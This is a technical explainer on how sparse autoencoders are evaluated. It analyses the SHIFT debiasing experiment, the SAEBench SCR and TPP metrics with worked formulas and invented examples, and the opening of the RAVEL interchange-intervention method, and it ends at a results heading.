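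The profession and gender columns depend on each other. Let c be the classifier's accuracy on the stereotyped half of the balanced set, and u its profession accuracy on the male nurses and female professors. On that second half, every answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender, so

profession accuracy = (c + u)/2

gender accuracy = (c + 1 − u)/2

Solving these with the figures in the table gives the original classifier an accuracy of 99.3 per cent on the stereotyped biographies and 24.5 per cent on the others. After SHIFT, the accuracies are 92.5 and 84.5 per cent. SHIFT therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the stereotyped half and raised it by 60 on the other. The loss comes from removing gender, which was a useful clue on the stereotyped half, and not from damage to the classifier, since the oracle also gets only 92.4 per cent there.

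SHIFT and the feature skyline have the same profession accuracy, but SHIFT is 13 points better on the worst group. The skyline was therefore not an upper limit, and people who read the latents chose which to ablate at least as well as a ranking based on labels that SHIFT did not have.

### Did the test need an SAE?

*Sparse Feature Circuits* presents the result as a practical application, and the neuron skyline did much worse even with its extra labels. This looks like good evidence that SAEs usefully separate gender from profession. But gender in a biography is mostly visible in a few words, and an Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this makes the task too easy to validate the method.

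Ten of the 55 ablated latents came from the SAE on the embedding, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. According to the post, ablating only those ten gives 85.6 per cent profession accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent on the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gives 84 per cent and 58.5 per cent. The ten embedding latents thus account for most of the improvement.

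The post also reports an experiment without an SAE. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts, then training a probe on layer 1 of the same model, gave 93.7 per cent accuracy and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which the SHIFT experiment used, the same method reached 86.5 per cent, a little below SHIFT.

Deleting words does require knowing that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues stress that SHIFT's users need not know the unwanted signal in advance, since they could in principle discover it by reading the latents that affect the classifier. This is an advantage, but the experiment is a weak test of it because everybody knew about gender from the beginning. The post says that its criticism is of the dataset and that SHIFT may still be a good method.

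### From SHIFT to a score

A benchmark cannot have people read dozens of latents for every SAE, so Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried two replacements for human judgment. The first ranked latents by their effect on the biased probe, then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to identify which were unrelated to the concept the researchers wanted to keep. The second used no language model and ranked latents by their effect on a separate probe trained to predict the spurious label.

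The language model judge's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues cite this correlation as the reason SAEBench uses only probe attribution, which saves the cost of a judge and avoids its possible biases.

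Replacing human judgment with a probe changes the experiment more than the correlation suggests. Choosing latents with a gender probe requires gender labels, which SHIFT did not have. SCR therefore corresponds to Marks and colleagues' feature skyline, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It does not test whether a person could notice the unwanted signal, which was SHIFT's advantage over deleting words.

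In SAEBench, one run of SCR goes as follows:

1. Choose a pair of classes, such as professors and nurses, and a second label, such as gender. Make a biased set in which the two labels always coincide and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe on the biased set.
3. Train another probe to predict the spurious label, and rank the latents by the size of their attribution to it, ignoring the sign.
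4. Zero the top k latents and add the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the result.
5. Apply the biased probe to the altered activations of the balanced set, without retraining it, and record its accuracy on the label to be kept.

SAEBench averages over eight class pairs, four from Bias in Bios and four from Amazon Reviews. The Amazon labels are product category and sentiment. It tries k from 5 to 500 latents and mainly reports k = 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect. Deleting pronouns doesn't remove the sentiment from a review, so the Amazon pairs partly address the complaint about easy datasets.

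The score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired label. A score of 0 means that the ablation did not help, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. For SHIFT's own figures this gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86. The neuron skyline gets 13.6/31.1, about 0.44.

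The table below applies the formula to profession accuracy, as SCR does, and to worst-group accuracy. The values are calculated here from the published accuracies, using the original classifier and the oracle from the SHIFT experiment as the two reference points.

| What the experimenters ablated | Formula on profession accuracy | Formula on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | 0.25 |
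| The 45 SHIFT latents outside the embedding | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| The 10 SHIFT latents in the embedding | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| All 55 SHIFT latents | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The feature skyline scores as well as SHIFT by SCR's formula, but on the worst group it falls well behind SHIFT and also behind the ten embedding latents. An average over the balanced set can therefore be high even when the classifier still fails on one group, which is a weakness in a metric meant to show whether a bias is gone.

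### What the attribution score leaves out

The SHIFT experiment used SAEs throughout the model, but one SAE can be enough. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) repeated the professor and nurse test on Pythia-70M with SAEs in different places. The biased probe initially scored 59 per cent. Sixteen standard SAEs, on the embedding and in five layers, raised this to 88 per cent, while the embedding SAE alone raised it to 86 per cent. A single TopK SAE on the residual stream, at the layer the probe reads, raised it to 90 per cent.

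This is convenient, because when the SAE and the probe are at the same layer, the effect of an ablation is simple algebra. Say the gender probe computes a score w·x + c, where w is its list of weights and c a constant, and answers "female" if the score is positive. The activation x is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e. Writing the reconstruction out as a sum over latents gives

score = c + w·b_dec + w·e + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

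Latent i contributes zᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, and zeroing it subtracts exactly that amount. Now average the contribution over women's biographies and subtract its average over men's:

attribution of latent i = (w·dᵢ) × (mean zᵢ for women − mean zᵢ for men)

Karvonen and colleagues' attribution score for a latent is the latent's share of the gap between the probe's average scores for women and men. The shares of all the latents and the error add up to the whole gap.

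A latent ranks high only if both factors are large. If w·dᵢ is 2 and the latent's mean activation is 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, its attribution is 1.6. A latent with a w·dᵢ of 5 that is equally active for both groups has an attribution of 0, so latents that are always active are left out. A latent that matches the concept perfectly, active for every woman and no man, also gets 0 if its decoder direction is orthogonal to w, which can happen when the probe relies on other directions for information about gender.

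The formula does not include the later layers of the language model. Step 5 of the procedure needs only w from labelled texts, dᵢ from the SAE, and zᵢ from activations recorded in advance. Karvonen and colleagues see avoiding computationally intensive runs of the model as an advantage of SCR. An evaluation takes about six minutes per SAE, plus some setup. SCR has no layers between the ablated latent and the probe, whereas in the SHIFT experiment an ablated embedding latent could affect the probe only through the layers in between.

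A latent can therefore raise the SCR score even if it has no effect on the model's output. In the constructed biographies, nothing later in the model used latent A's direction, yet latent A would rank first for a gender probe that relied on that direction. Zeroing it could completely debias a classifier without changing the pronouns the model writes. A latent that does influence the pronouns adds nothing to the score if the probe gives its direction no weight.

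A test of behaviour has to look at the model's own answers. Shan and Mueller set out to do this with Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They ablated SAE latents and measured both the remaining bias and whether the model could still recognise demographic groups. Ablating latents chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while recognition of names stayed accurate. Even a high SCR score does not provide this kind of evidence about changing a model's behaviour.

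Unlike sparse probing, SCR can test whether latents carry one label without the other. Because the balanced set separates the labels, a latent that responds to both female names and hospital words is a liability, since zeroing it removes information about profession as well as gender. A good score is thus some evidence that the chosen latents carry one label without much of the other, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. The score covers the 20 latents as a group, so some of them could still be poor matches for gender.

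### Who decides what is spurious

In the biased set, sorting the texts into professors and nurses gives the same two groups as sorting them into men and women. Nothing in the texts or the model shows which of these distinctions is the wrong one for the classifier to use. As Marks and colleagues write, "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*".

In the 2024 experiments, the choice even depended on the language model. The table shows the accuracies on balanced data that Karvonen and colleagues report for their biased probes, before ablation and after the most successful ablation with any SAE.

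| Model and class pair | Gender, before → after | Profession, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 |

On Pythia, the probes relied mostly on gender, so the experimenters ablated gender latents to improve profession accuracy. On Gemma, the probes relied mostly on profession, so they ablated profession latents to improve gender accuracy. After ablation with the best SAE for architects and journalists, the Gemma probe classified gender very accurately but could barely distinguish the two professions.

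This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE keeps two labelled concepts in different latents, since separation works in both directions, but nobody would call it removing a bias. The name "spurious correlation removal" suggests that the metric identifies something false about the world or unwanted in the model, but it only reflects a choice about which of two labels to keep.

The probe's bias also depends on how it is trained. With a large batch size (the number of texts per training step), the probe on Gemma hardly learned gender, and its gender accuracy stayed below 55 per cent. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary.

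The metric works only if the biased probe has learned both labels fairly evenly. The equations for the SHIFT classifier imply that the probe's accuracies on the two labels average at most 75 per cent on balanced data. If one is 95 per cent and the other near 50, the probe has learned almost nothing about the second label, so ablation has almost nothing to uncover. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose class pairs for which the biased probe reached at least 60 per cent on both labels. An SCR score thus depends on both the SAE and a probe whose bias the experimenters had to tune.

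### The case for zero ablation

Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero instead of steering them, which means setting them to some other chosen value. They chose zeroing because it removes a concept's influence only if the zeroed latents capture the whole concept.

The algebra supports them. Setting latent i to −M instead of zero changes the probe's score by

−(zᵢ + M)(w·dᵢ)

which the experimenter can make as large as they like by increasing M. Zeroing can remove only what the latent was contributing. Suppose ten latents each have an activation of 1 and each add 1 to the gender score. Zeroing one leaves nine tenths of the signal in place. Setting the same latent to −9 cancels the signal entirely, although the other nine are untouched. SAEBench's unlearning test, which tries to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, uses negative multipliers from 25 to 200, so the difference is far from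 academic.

Adding the reconstruction error back also makes the test stricter, because an SAE cannot score well by failing to encode gender. Any gender information it misses stays in the error and still reaches the probe, however many latents the experimenter zeroes.

So ablation requires completeness, but it is less clear whether the SCR score measures it. The score depends on accuracy, which depends only on whether the probe's output is above or below zero.

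Suppose a biased probe predicts "nurse" when its output is positive. It adds 1.5 for a woman and subtracts 1.5 for a man, then adds 1 for a nurse and subtracts 1 for a professor. The probe gets every male nurse and female professor wrong, because gender outweighs profession. An ablation that shrinks gender's contribution to just under 1 for both sexes makes every answer correct, so the SCR score is a perfect 1 even though nearly two thirds of the gender signal remains. In real biographies the cues vary in strength, so accuracy would rise gradually, but the probe still only needs gender to stop outweighing profession. The amnesic probing experiment on BERT guarded against leaving signal behind by training new probes until none could recover the property, but SCR does not train a new gender probe after the ablation.

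Zeroing can also fail for a reason unrelated to completeness. Suppose two SAEs both reconstruct the activations in this example perfectly. The first has one gender latent, which is on for women and adds 3 to the probe's output. The second has one latent for women, which adds 1.5, and one for men, which subtracts 1.5. In both, the profession latent is on for nurses and adds 2. The constant part of the output is −2.5 for the first SAE and −1 for the second, so the probe's output before ablation is the same for both.

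| Biography | Output before ablation | First SAE, gender latent zeroed | Second SAE, both gender latents zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Male professor | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

With the second SAE, the probe classifies everyone correctly and the SCR score is 1. With the first, it classifies everyone as a professor, so its accuracy stays at 50 per cent and the score is 0. This happens even though the ablation removed gender completely and the probe's outputs still differ between nurses and professors. Zeroing a latent for women makes the probe treat everyone as a man, but its cut-off was set for a mixture of men and women. Moving the cut-off, or replacing the latent's value with its average instead of zero, would fix this.

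These numbers are invented, and real SAEs usually have latents for both men and women, whose effects partly cancel. But SHIFT's results are consistent with a shift of this kind. Retraining the probe on the same biased data after the ablation, a step SCR doesn't include, raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 89.0 per cent. Retraining adjusts all the other weights as well as the cut-off, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from changing the cut-off.

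### Wider SAEs do worse

If ablation tests whether a few latents capture a concept, SCR scores should fall when an SAE spreads the concept over more latents. Concepts seem to spread this way as SAEs get wider. In SAEBench, most designs scored lower on SCR as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR scores and ReLU SAEs the worst. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also did worse on SCR as they got wider.

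Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, the tendency of wider SAEs to replace one general latent with several narrower ones. Suppose a small SAE has 15 latents that carry gender information, and a wide one has 60 that carry equal shares of it. Zeroing the top 20 removes all of the gender information from the small SAE but only a third from the wide one. The hierarchical design of a Matryoshka SAE can preserve a general gender latent as the SAE grows. Karvonen and colleagues also mention feature absorption as a possible cause.

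SAEBench also considers a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE. It rejects this because the decline persists when k varies from 5 to 500. But its plot appears to compare the two widths at the same k each time, which rules out a peculiarity of k = 20 but not the effect of the fraction. A better test would compare, say, 20 latents in an SAE of 16,000 with 80 in one of 65,000. Feature splitting also predicts that a wider SAE needs a larger k, so the two explanations are harder to separate than SAEBench implies.

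Some of the results don't fit the splitting explanation well. ReLU SAEs also improved from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, according to the caption of the same plot, although they have no hierarchy. Perhaps they had more room to improve because their scores were the lowest. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts like profession too weakly for the test to work. Some of the decline could also come from undertraining, since every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, whatever its width, and they say larger SAEs might benefit from more.

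Even if feature splitting is the right explanation, a wide SAE may not deserve its lower score. It could have one latent for "she", another for "Mrs" and others for particular women's names, each matching its own concept very well, and still score poorly on SCR because there are too many of them to fit into a budget of 20. In SAEBench, the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a description of it, generally rose with width while SCR fell.

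SCR therefore gives higher scores to SAEs whose latents are about as general as the labels in the dataset. This makes sense if the goal is to remove gender by zeroing a few latents. But a high score is much weaker evidence that the latents correspond to real concepts, since "gender" is no more real than "Mrs". A more basic problem is that SCR failed several reliability checks at its standard settings in Chanin's audit, and he advises against using it to evaluate SAEs at all.

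SCR is also hard to extend to new concepts because it needs texts with two binary labels, including examples of all four combinations, and few datasets have these. Karvonen and colleagues therefore developed a version for ordinary datasets with several classes.

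## Targeted probe perturbation: does ablation damage only one classifier?

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label per text. The experimenter trains a separate probe for each class, zeroes the latents that matter most to one probe, and checks whether that probe loses accuracy while the others keep theirs. SCR instead tests whether ablation corrects a biased classifier.

### Five probes and 25 accuracies

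SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) runs TPP on five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories from Amazon Reviews (toys and games, phones and accessories, industrial and scientific supplies, musical instruments, and electronics). The accountant probe has to distinguish accountants' biographies from a random mix of biographies from the other four professions, and the other probes work the same way.

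For each class, the experimenter ranks the latents by the same attribution score that SCR uses. The score is a latent's share of the gap between the probe's average output on the class and its average output on everything else. SCR ignores the score's sign, but TPP selects the latents with the largest positive scores, because Karvonen and colleagues want only latents that contribute to the class.

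The sign doesn't quite guarantee this, because the score is a product of two factors and is also positive when both are negative. Suppose a latent for dental words lowers the accountant probe's output by 4 whenever it is on, and it is on for a quarter of non-accountants and no accountants. Its attribution to the accountant probe is (−4) × (0 − 0.25) = 1. A latent that raises the output by 1 on every accountant's biography and is off everywhere else gets the same score. To exclude the dental latent, the experimenter would also have to require that a latent be more active on the class than off it.

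Next, the experimenter zeroes the top k latents for one class, adds the reconstruction error back, and applies all five probes to the result without retraining them. Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of class j's probe before any ablation, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the experimenter zeroes the latents chosen for class i. Each dataset gives 25 values of Aᵢⱼ, which form a square matrix. The five on the diagonal (i = j) show what happened to the targeted probes, and the other 20 show the side effects. The score is

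TPP = mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i = j, minus mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i ≠ j

or the average damage on the diagonal minus the average damage off it. As in SCR, k runs from 5 to 500 and the main results use 20. An evaluation takes about two minutes per SAE.

### Three invented SAEs

Suppose there are three classes, and each probe correctly classifies 95 per cent of its test texts before ablation. The table shows the probes' accuracies after ablation for three SAEs.

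| SAE | Latents zeroed | Accountant probe (%) | Dentist probe (%) | Filmmaker probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accountant | 60 | 94 | 93 |
| Clean | Dentist | 95 | 55 | 94 |
| Clean | Filmmaker | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| Entangled | Accountant | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Entangled | Dentist | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Entangled | Filmmaker | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Spread out | Accountant | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| Spread out | Dentist | 95 | 88 | 93 |
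| Spread out | Filmmaker | 94 | 94 | 89 |

Averaging the drops from 95 per cent gives the scores.

| SAE | Mean drop, targeted probe | Mean drop, other probes | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35 points | 1 point | 0.34 |
| Entangled | 35 points | 30 points | 0.05 |
| Spread out | 6 points | 1 point | 0.05 |

The clean SAE's 0.34 is a high score. If half of each probe's test texts belong to its class, a probe that answers "no" for every text is still right half the time, so the targeted probes can hardly lose more than 45 points of accuracy.

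The other two SAEs have the same score for opposite reasons. In the entangled SAE, the chosen latents carry the targeted class but also much of what the other probes rely on. In the third SAE, each class is spread over so many latents that zeroing a few has little effect on any probe. SAEBench calls the two requirements isolation and completeness, and a single TPP score doesn't show which of them an SAE failed. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) deals with this by reporting the intended damage, the unintended damage and the total separately.

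### A minus sign and a maximum

The formula printed in SAEBench has the subtraction the other way round, with Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ in both brackets. Ablation lowers accuracy, so the clean SAE above would score −0.34 and a perfect SAE would have the most negative score. Published scores are positive, and higher is better. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reprints this version of the formula but says that a high score indicates good disentanglement. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) works through an example with books, electronics and home supplies, gets negative changes, and says the score would be reported as positive because TPP is "normalized in practice". Reversing the subtraction makes the score positive without any normalization. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the score as the mean accuracy drop of the targeted probes minus that of the others, which agrees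 with the published numbers.

Another discrepancy is that the 2024 paper that introduced TPP, by Karvonen and colleagues, has a maximum in both terms where SAEBench has a mean. The maximum of several negative changes is the one closest to zero, so the formula, taken literally, compares the least damaged targeted probe with the least damaged untargeted probe. For the three SAEs above it gives −0.30, −0.05 and −0.05, which is the same ranking. But if one of the entangled SAE's six off-diagonal accuracies had stayed at 95 per cent, that SAE would have tied with the clean one at −0.30, because the other five would not have affected the score. The maximum is probably a misprint, because the description of TPP that Karvonen and colleagues published with the first release of SAEBench in December 2024 already has the mean.

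### What changes from SCR, and what stays the same

TPP doesn't need SCR's paired labels or a decision about which of two labels is spurious, so it can run on any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. *ClasSAE* (2026), which proposes SAEs whose latents line up with known classes, applies TPP to 50 randomly sampled concepts, something that would be hard to do with SCR.

Like SCR, TPP measures an effect on probes, so a high score doesn't show that the language model would behave differently. TPP also uses the same probes to select the latents and to measure the damage.

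The two metrics also score shifts across the probe's cut-off differently. Suppose the dentist probe's output is 3 for dentists and −2 for everyone else, and the ablation lowers these to −1 and −4. The probe now classifies every text as not about a dentist, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which TPP counts as the greatest possible damage. But dentists still get a higher output than the others, and moving the cut-off to −2.5 would make the probe perfect again. An ablation that pushes everyone to the same side of the cut-off fails in SCR, but TPP counts this sort of shift as a success if it happens to the targeted probe, even when most of the information about the class remains.

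### Isolation when classes exclude each other

Every text in TPP's datasets has exactly one class. No biography is labelled both "accountant" and "architect", so TPP cannot test whether removing "accountant" from such a text would leave "architect" intact. In SCR, by contrast, gender and profession vary independently in the balanced set. "Isolation" in TPP means that the latents important for recognising one class are not important for recognising the other classes, which is little evidence about concepts outside the list.

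Because the classes exclude each other, even an SAE with perfect latents could lose credit. Suppose half of the architect probe's test texts are about architects and the rest are divided equally among the other four professions. If an SAE's accountant latents are active only on accountants' biographies, zeroing them can change the probe's output on only an eighth of these texts, so its accuracy can fall by at most 12.5 points. It may well fall somewhat, because the probe may have learned that accounting words mean "not an architect". Without that evidence, the probe could mistake some accountants for architects.

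By the same arithmetic, TPP does not penalize a latent that is active on only one class's texts, whatever the latent responds to. This would include a latent for the letters "CPA" or one for the standard wording of a directory of accountants. If four of the professions were mostly male and the fifth was nursing, latents for "she" could largely pass for nursing latents. SCR was designed to detect this confusion, but TPP has no texts set aside for that purpose.

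Shared vocabulary can also lower the TPP score. Reviews of phones and of electronics both mention batteries, so a "battery" latent could be among the top 20 for phones. If the electronics probe also depends on that latent, zeroing it lowers the score, even if the latent matches the concept of a battery perfectly. An SAE with only separate latents for "phone battery" and "laptop battery" might score higher. Texts about attorneys and dentists share fewer distinctive words, so the same SAE could seem more disentangled on professions than on products because of the choice of classes.

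A shared latent can also raise the score. Suppose we test the electronics probe on 1,000 reviews, of which 500 are of electronics, 125 of phones and 375 of other products. The word "battery" makes the probe wrongly accept 40 phone reviews and correctly accept 30 electronics reviews that it would otherwise miss. Zeroing the battery latent changes all 70 answers, correcting 40 and spoiling 30, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. The TPP formula counts this rise as negative damage to an untargeted probe, so the score is slightly higher than if the ablation had left that probe unchanged. Counting changed answers instead of changes in accuracy would reveal the overlap.

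A high TPP score therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about concept matching. The claim is that a few latents together carry much of the information a linear probe uses to tell one class from certain others, and that the probes for those other classes still work without them.

### The 2024 validation

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the metric behaved as a measure of SAE quality should. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents zeroed, TopK SAEs and Google's JumpReLU SAEs (which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold) clearly outscored standard ReLU SAEs. They also scored six TopK and six standard SAEs at five points in training, from untrained to the full 200 million tokens, and found that scores rose on average. The TopK SAEs had reached 80 per cent of their final score after a tenth of the training, and the standard SAEs after nearly a third.

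For these results, the same language model judge as in SCR rated, from 0 to 4, how related each latent was to each class, based on the texts that activated the latent most and the words it promoted. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at r = 0.88, slightly higher than for SCR, which supports leaving the judge out, as SAEBench does. But the filter was lenient, keeping any latent rated 1 or higher, and the judge could give a 1 even when no example was directly related to the class and only single words were distantly related. If this filter let most latents through, the two sets of scores were likely to agree anyway.

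TPP results with and without the judge did not agree on untrained SAEs. Without the judge, a randomly initialised standard SAE did relatively well, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its density. About 9,000 of its latents were active at once, although the model's activation has only 2,304 dimensions. The two sets of results began to correlate once training had made the SAE sparser.

This exception is important, although it appears in an appendix. Among thousands of active latents with arbitrary directions, some will align with a probe's weights by chance, and attribution will find them. Zeroing 50 of these could damage that probe much more than the others, even if none of the latents is meaningful. The score would then come from the labels used to choose the latents, and the SAE would contribute little more than a large set of directions. The judge presumably removed such latents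 because it found no connection between them and the class.

The validation was also fragile in other settings. Chanin later found that when he zeroed 50 or more latents, TPP fell over the course of training. Karvonen and colleagues themselves found higher scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model than on a trained one.

### The preference for dense SAEs

In SAEBench, TPP scores were highest above an L0 of 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues list this among their unexpected findings. RAVEL scores showed a similar pattern, but it was particularly strong for TPP and absent for SCR. In 2024, the best sparsity for TPP already differed markedly from the best for the SHIFT-based test.

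This result is strange if TPP rewards completeness, because when more latents are active at once, each concept should be spread across more of them, and zeroing 20 should remove less of it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that greater sparsity forces an SAE to combine several concepts in each of the few latents it can activate. A latent for accountants might then also carry information about offices or qualifications that the attorney probe uses, so zeroing it would damage that probe too. With 400 active latents, the SAE could represent these concepts separately.

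This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why SCR behaves differently. SCR uses the same two datasets, ranks latents with nearly the same attribution score and zeroes the same number of them. If sparse SAEs mix gender with profession, SCR scores should fall too. Perhaps sparsity makes SAEs mix similar professions before it makes them mix profession with gender, so that only TPP scores fall at first.

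The cut-off could also be responsible. A dense SAE probably has more latents that are active on most texts, and zeroing one of them changes a probe's output on nearly every text. This would lower an SCR score but could raise a TPP score, provided the latent mattered much more to the targeted probe than to the others. The untrained SAE's good result also suggests that density can help for reasons unrelated to disentanglement, although an L0 of 400 is far below 9,000.

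Separating the two halves of the score would help decide between these explanations. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, denser SAEs should score higher mainly because they damage the other probes less. If the gain comes mostly from greater damage to the targeted probe, the choice of latents or the cut-off is the more likely explanation.

Comparing two SAE designs on TPP means little unless their L0 values are similar. Within the usual L0 range, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents had the best TPP scores on Gemma-2-2B, and ReLU SAEs had the worst. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs scored lower the wider they were, as on SCR.

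### How many latents to zero

The choice of k can also change the ranking. Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between designs were consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, which they consider too many for a person to examine. Papers use different values within the smaller range. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), an early paper to use the metric, compared GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes by zeroing up to 50 latents, while *AdaptiveK* reports results for 10 and 20.

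*ClasSAE* found that one SAE could beat another at small k and lose to it at large k. If an SAE concentrates a class in three latents, ablation has nearly all its effect by k = 5, and ablating the next 15 latents may mostly damage other probes. An SAE that spreads the class over 40 latents improves steadily until k reaches 40. *ClasSAE* therefore adds a version with no fixed k, which reduces each latent in proportion to how strongly it is firing and how closely its activity is associated with the class. Latents that are common but weakly active stay almost unchanged. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff in the ranking, but the experimenter still has to choose the overall strength of the edit, so *ClasSAE* reports the average edit strength alongside the score.

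## RAVEL: can one attribute of an entity be changed without the others?

RAVEL (short for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models") measures an intervention's effect on the language model's own output, whereas SCR and TPP measure only the effect on a probe. The experimenter changes one fact about an entity inside the model, such as the country a city is in, and checks that the model's answers about the entity's other attributes stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test to compare several families of interpretability methods, including SAEs.

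### Moving Paris to Japan

Each test is an interchange intervention. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the country of" and the source prompt, which supplies the new values, is "Tokyo is a large city". The source prompt doesn't have to mention countries, because the model should retrieve what it knows about Tokyo when it reads the name. For an SAE, the test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, take the activation at "Tokyo" in a chosen layer, and encode it with the SAE.
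2. Run the model on the base prompt and encode the activation at "Paris" in the same layer.
3. Give the latents chosen for "country" their Tokyo values and leave all the other latents at their Paris values.
4. Decode the result, put it in place of the original activation at "Paris", and let the later layers run.

If C is the set of latents chosen for "country", the new activation is

x_new = b_dec + (sum of zᵢ(Tokyo)dᵢ over i in C) + (sum of zᵢ(Paris)dᵢ over all other i)

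The model should now complete the prompt with "Japan" instead of "France". The experimenter then makes the same replacement on the prompt "People in Paris speak", which the model should still complete with "French".

Both checks are necessary. If C contained every latent, Paris would in effect become Tokyo, and the model would change the country to "Japan" as intended but also change the language to "Japanese". If C were empty, the model would correctly keep "French" but would also still say "France".

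Many names take up several tokens. Huang and colleagues intervene only on the last token, where the model has probably gathered information about the whole name.

### Cause, Isolation and the five entity types

The two checks give two scores for each attribute:

Cause = share of prompts about the swapped attribute on which the model gives the source entity's value

Isolation = share of prompts about another attribute on which the model still gives the base entity's value, averaged over the other attributes

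Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Suppose that after a country swap, the model gives the new country on 70 per cent of country prompts. It still gives the old language on 90 per cent of language prompts and the old continent on 50 per cent of continent prompts. Cause is 70 and Isolation, the average of 90 and 50, is also 70, so Disentangle is 70.

The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes. RAVEL has five types.

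| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

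Huang and colleagues deliberately included attributes that are related in different ways. For example, a city's country determines its continent, and its time zone is a good clue to its country. They also tested, in separate settings, whether the chosen features generalise to entities that were not in the training data and to new prompt wordings.

### Binary masks and distributed alignment search

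SAE training doesn't label any latent "country", so the experimenter has to find the set C. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and kept the latents with large enough weights. This is a kind of probing, so it may not pick the latents that the model uses.

A binary mask avoids this problem because its training uses the model's answers. Each latent gets an adjustable number mᵢ, and during training the experimenter replaces the latent's value with a mixture of the two cities' values:

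(1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) zᵢ(Paris) + σ(mᵢ/T) zᵢ(Tokyo)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the m's to make the model's output match the expected answer, such as "Japan". The experimenter gradually lowers T, which pushes every σ value towards 0 or 1, so each latent ends up either swapped or left alone. The same procedure works on neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains on the model's answers, but it learns new directions instead of choosing among existing units. If the rows of a matrix W are k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, DAS swaps the part of the activation that lies along them:

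x_new = x(Paris) − WᵀW x(Paris) + WᵀW x(Tokyo)

A made-up example with two neurons shows why this can help. Suppose the model represents a city's country by a number a and its language by a number b, and that the first neuron equals a + b and the second a − b. Paris has a = 3 and b = 1, so its neurons are 4 and 2. Tokyo has a = 5 and b = 4, so its neurons are 9 and 1. To change only Paris's country to Tokyo's, a must become 5 while b stays 1. Replacing Paris's first neuron with Tokyo's gives 9 and 2, which corresponds to a = 5.5 and b = 3.5, so both values are wrong. DAS could learn the direction along which only a varies and swap the value along that direction, giving neurons of 6 and 4, which corresponds to a = 5 and b = 1.

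An SAE with one latent for a and another for b would do equally well. DAS therefore serves as a skyline for SAEs. If DAS separates two attributes, the activation contains directions that an SAE could in principle have found.

The ordinary versions of both methods train only on answers that should change. The multi-task versions, which Huang and colleagues introduced, also train on answers that should stay the same, so they optimise Cause and Isolation together.

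### Results on Llama2-7B

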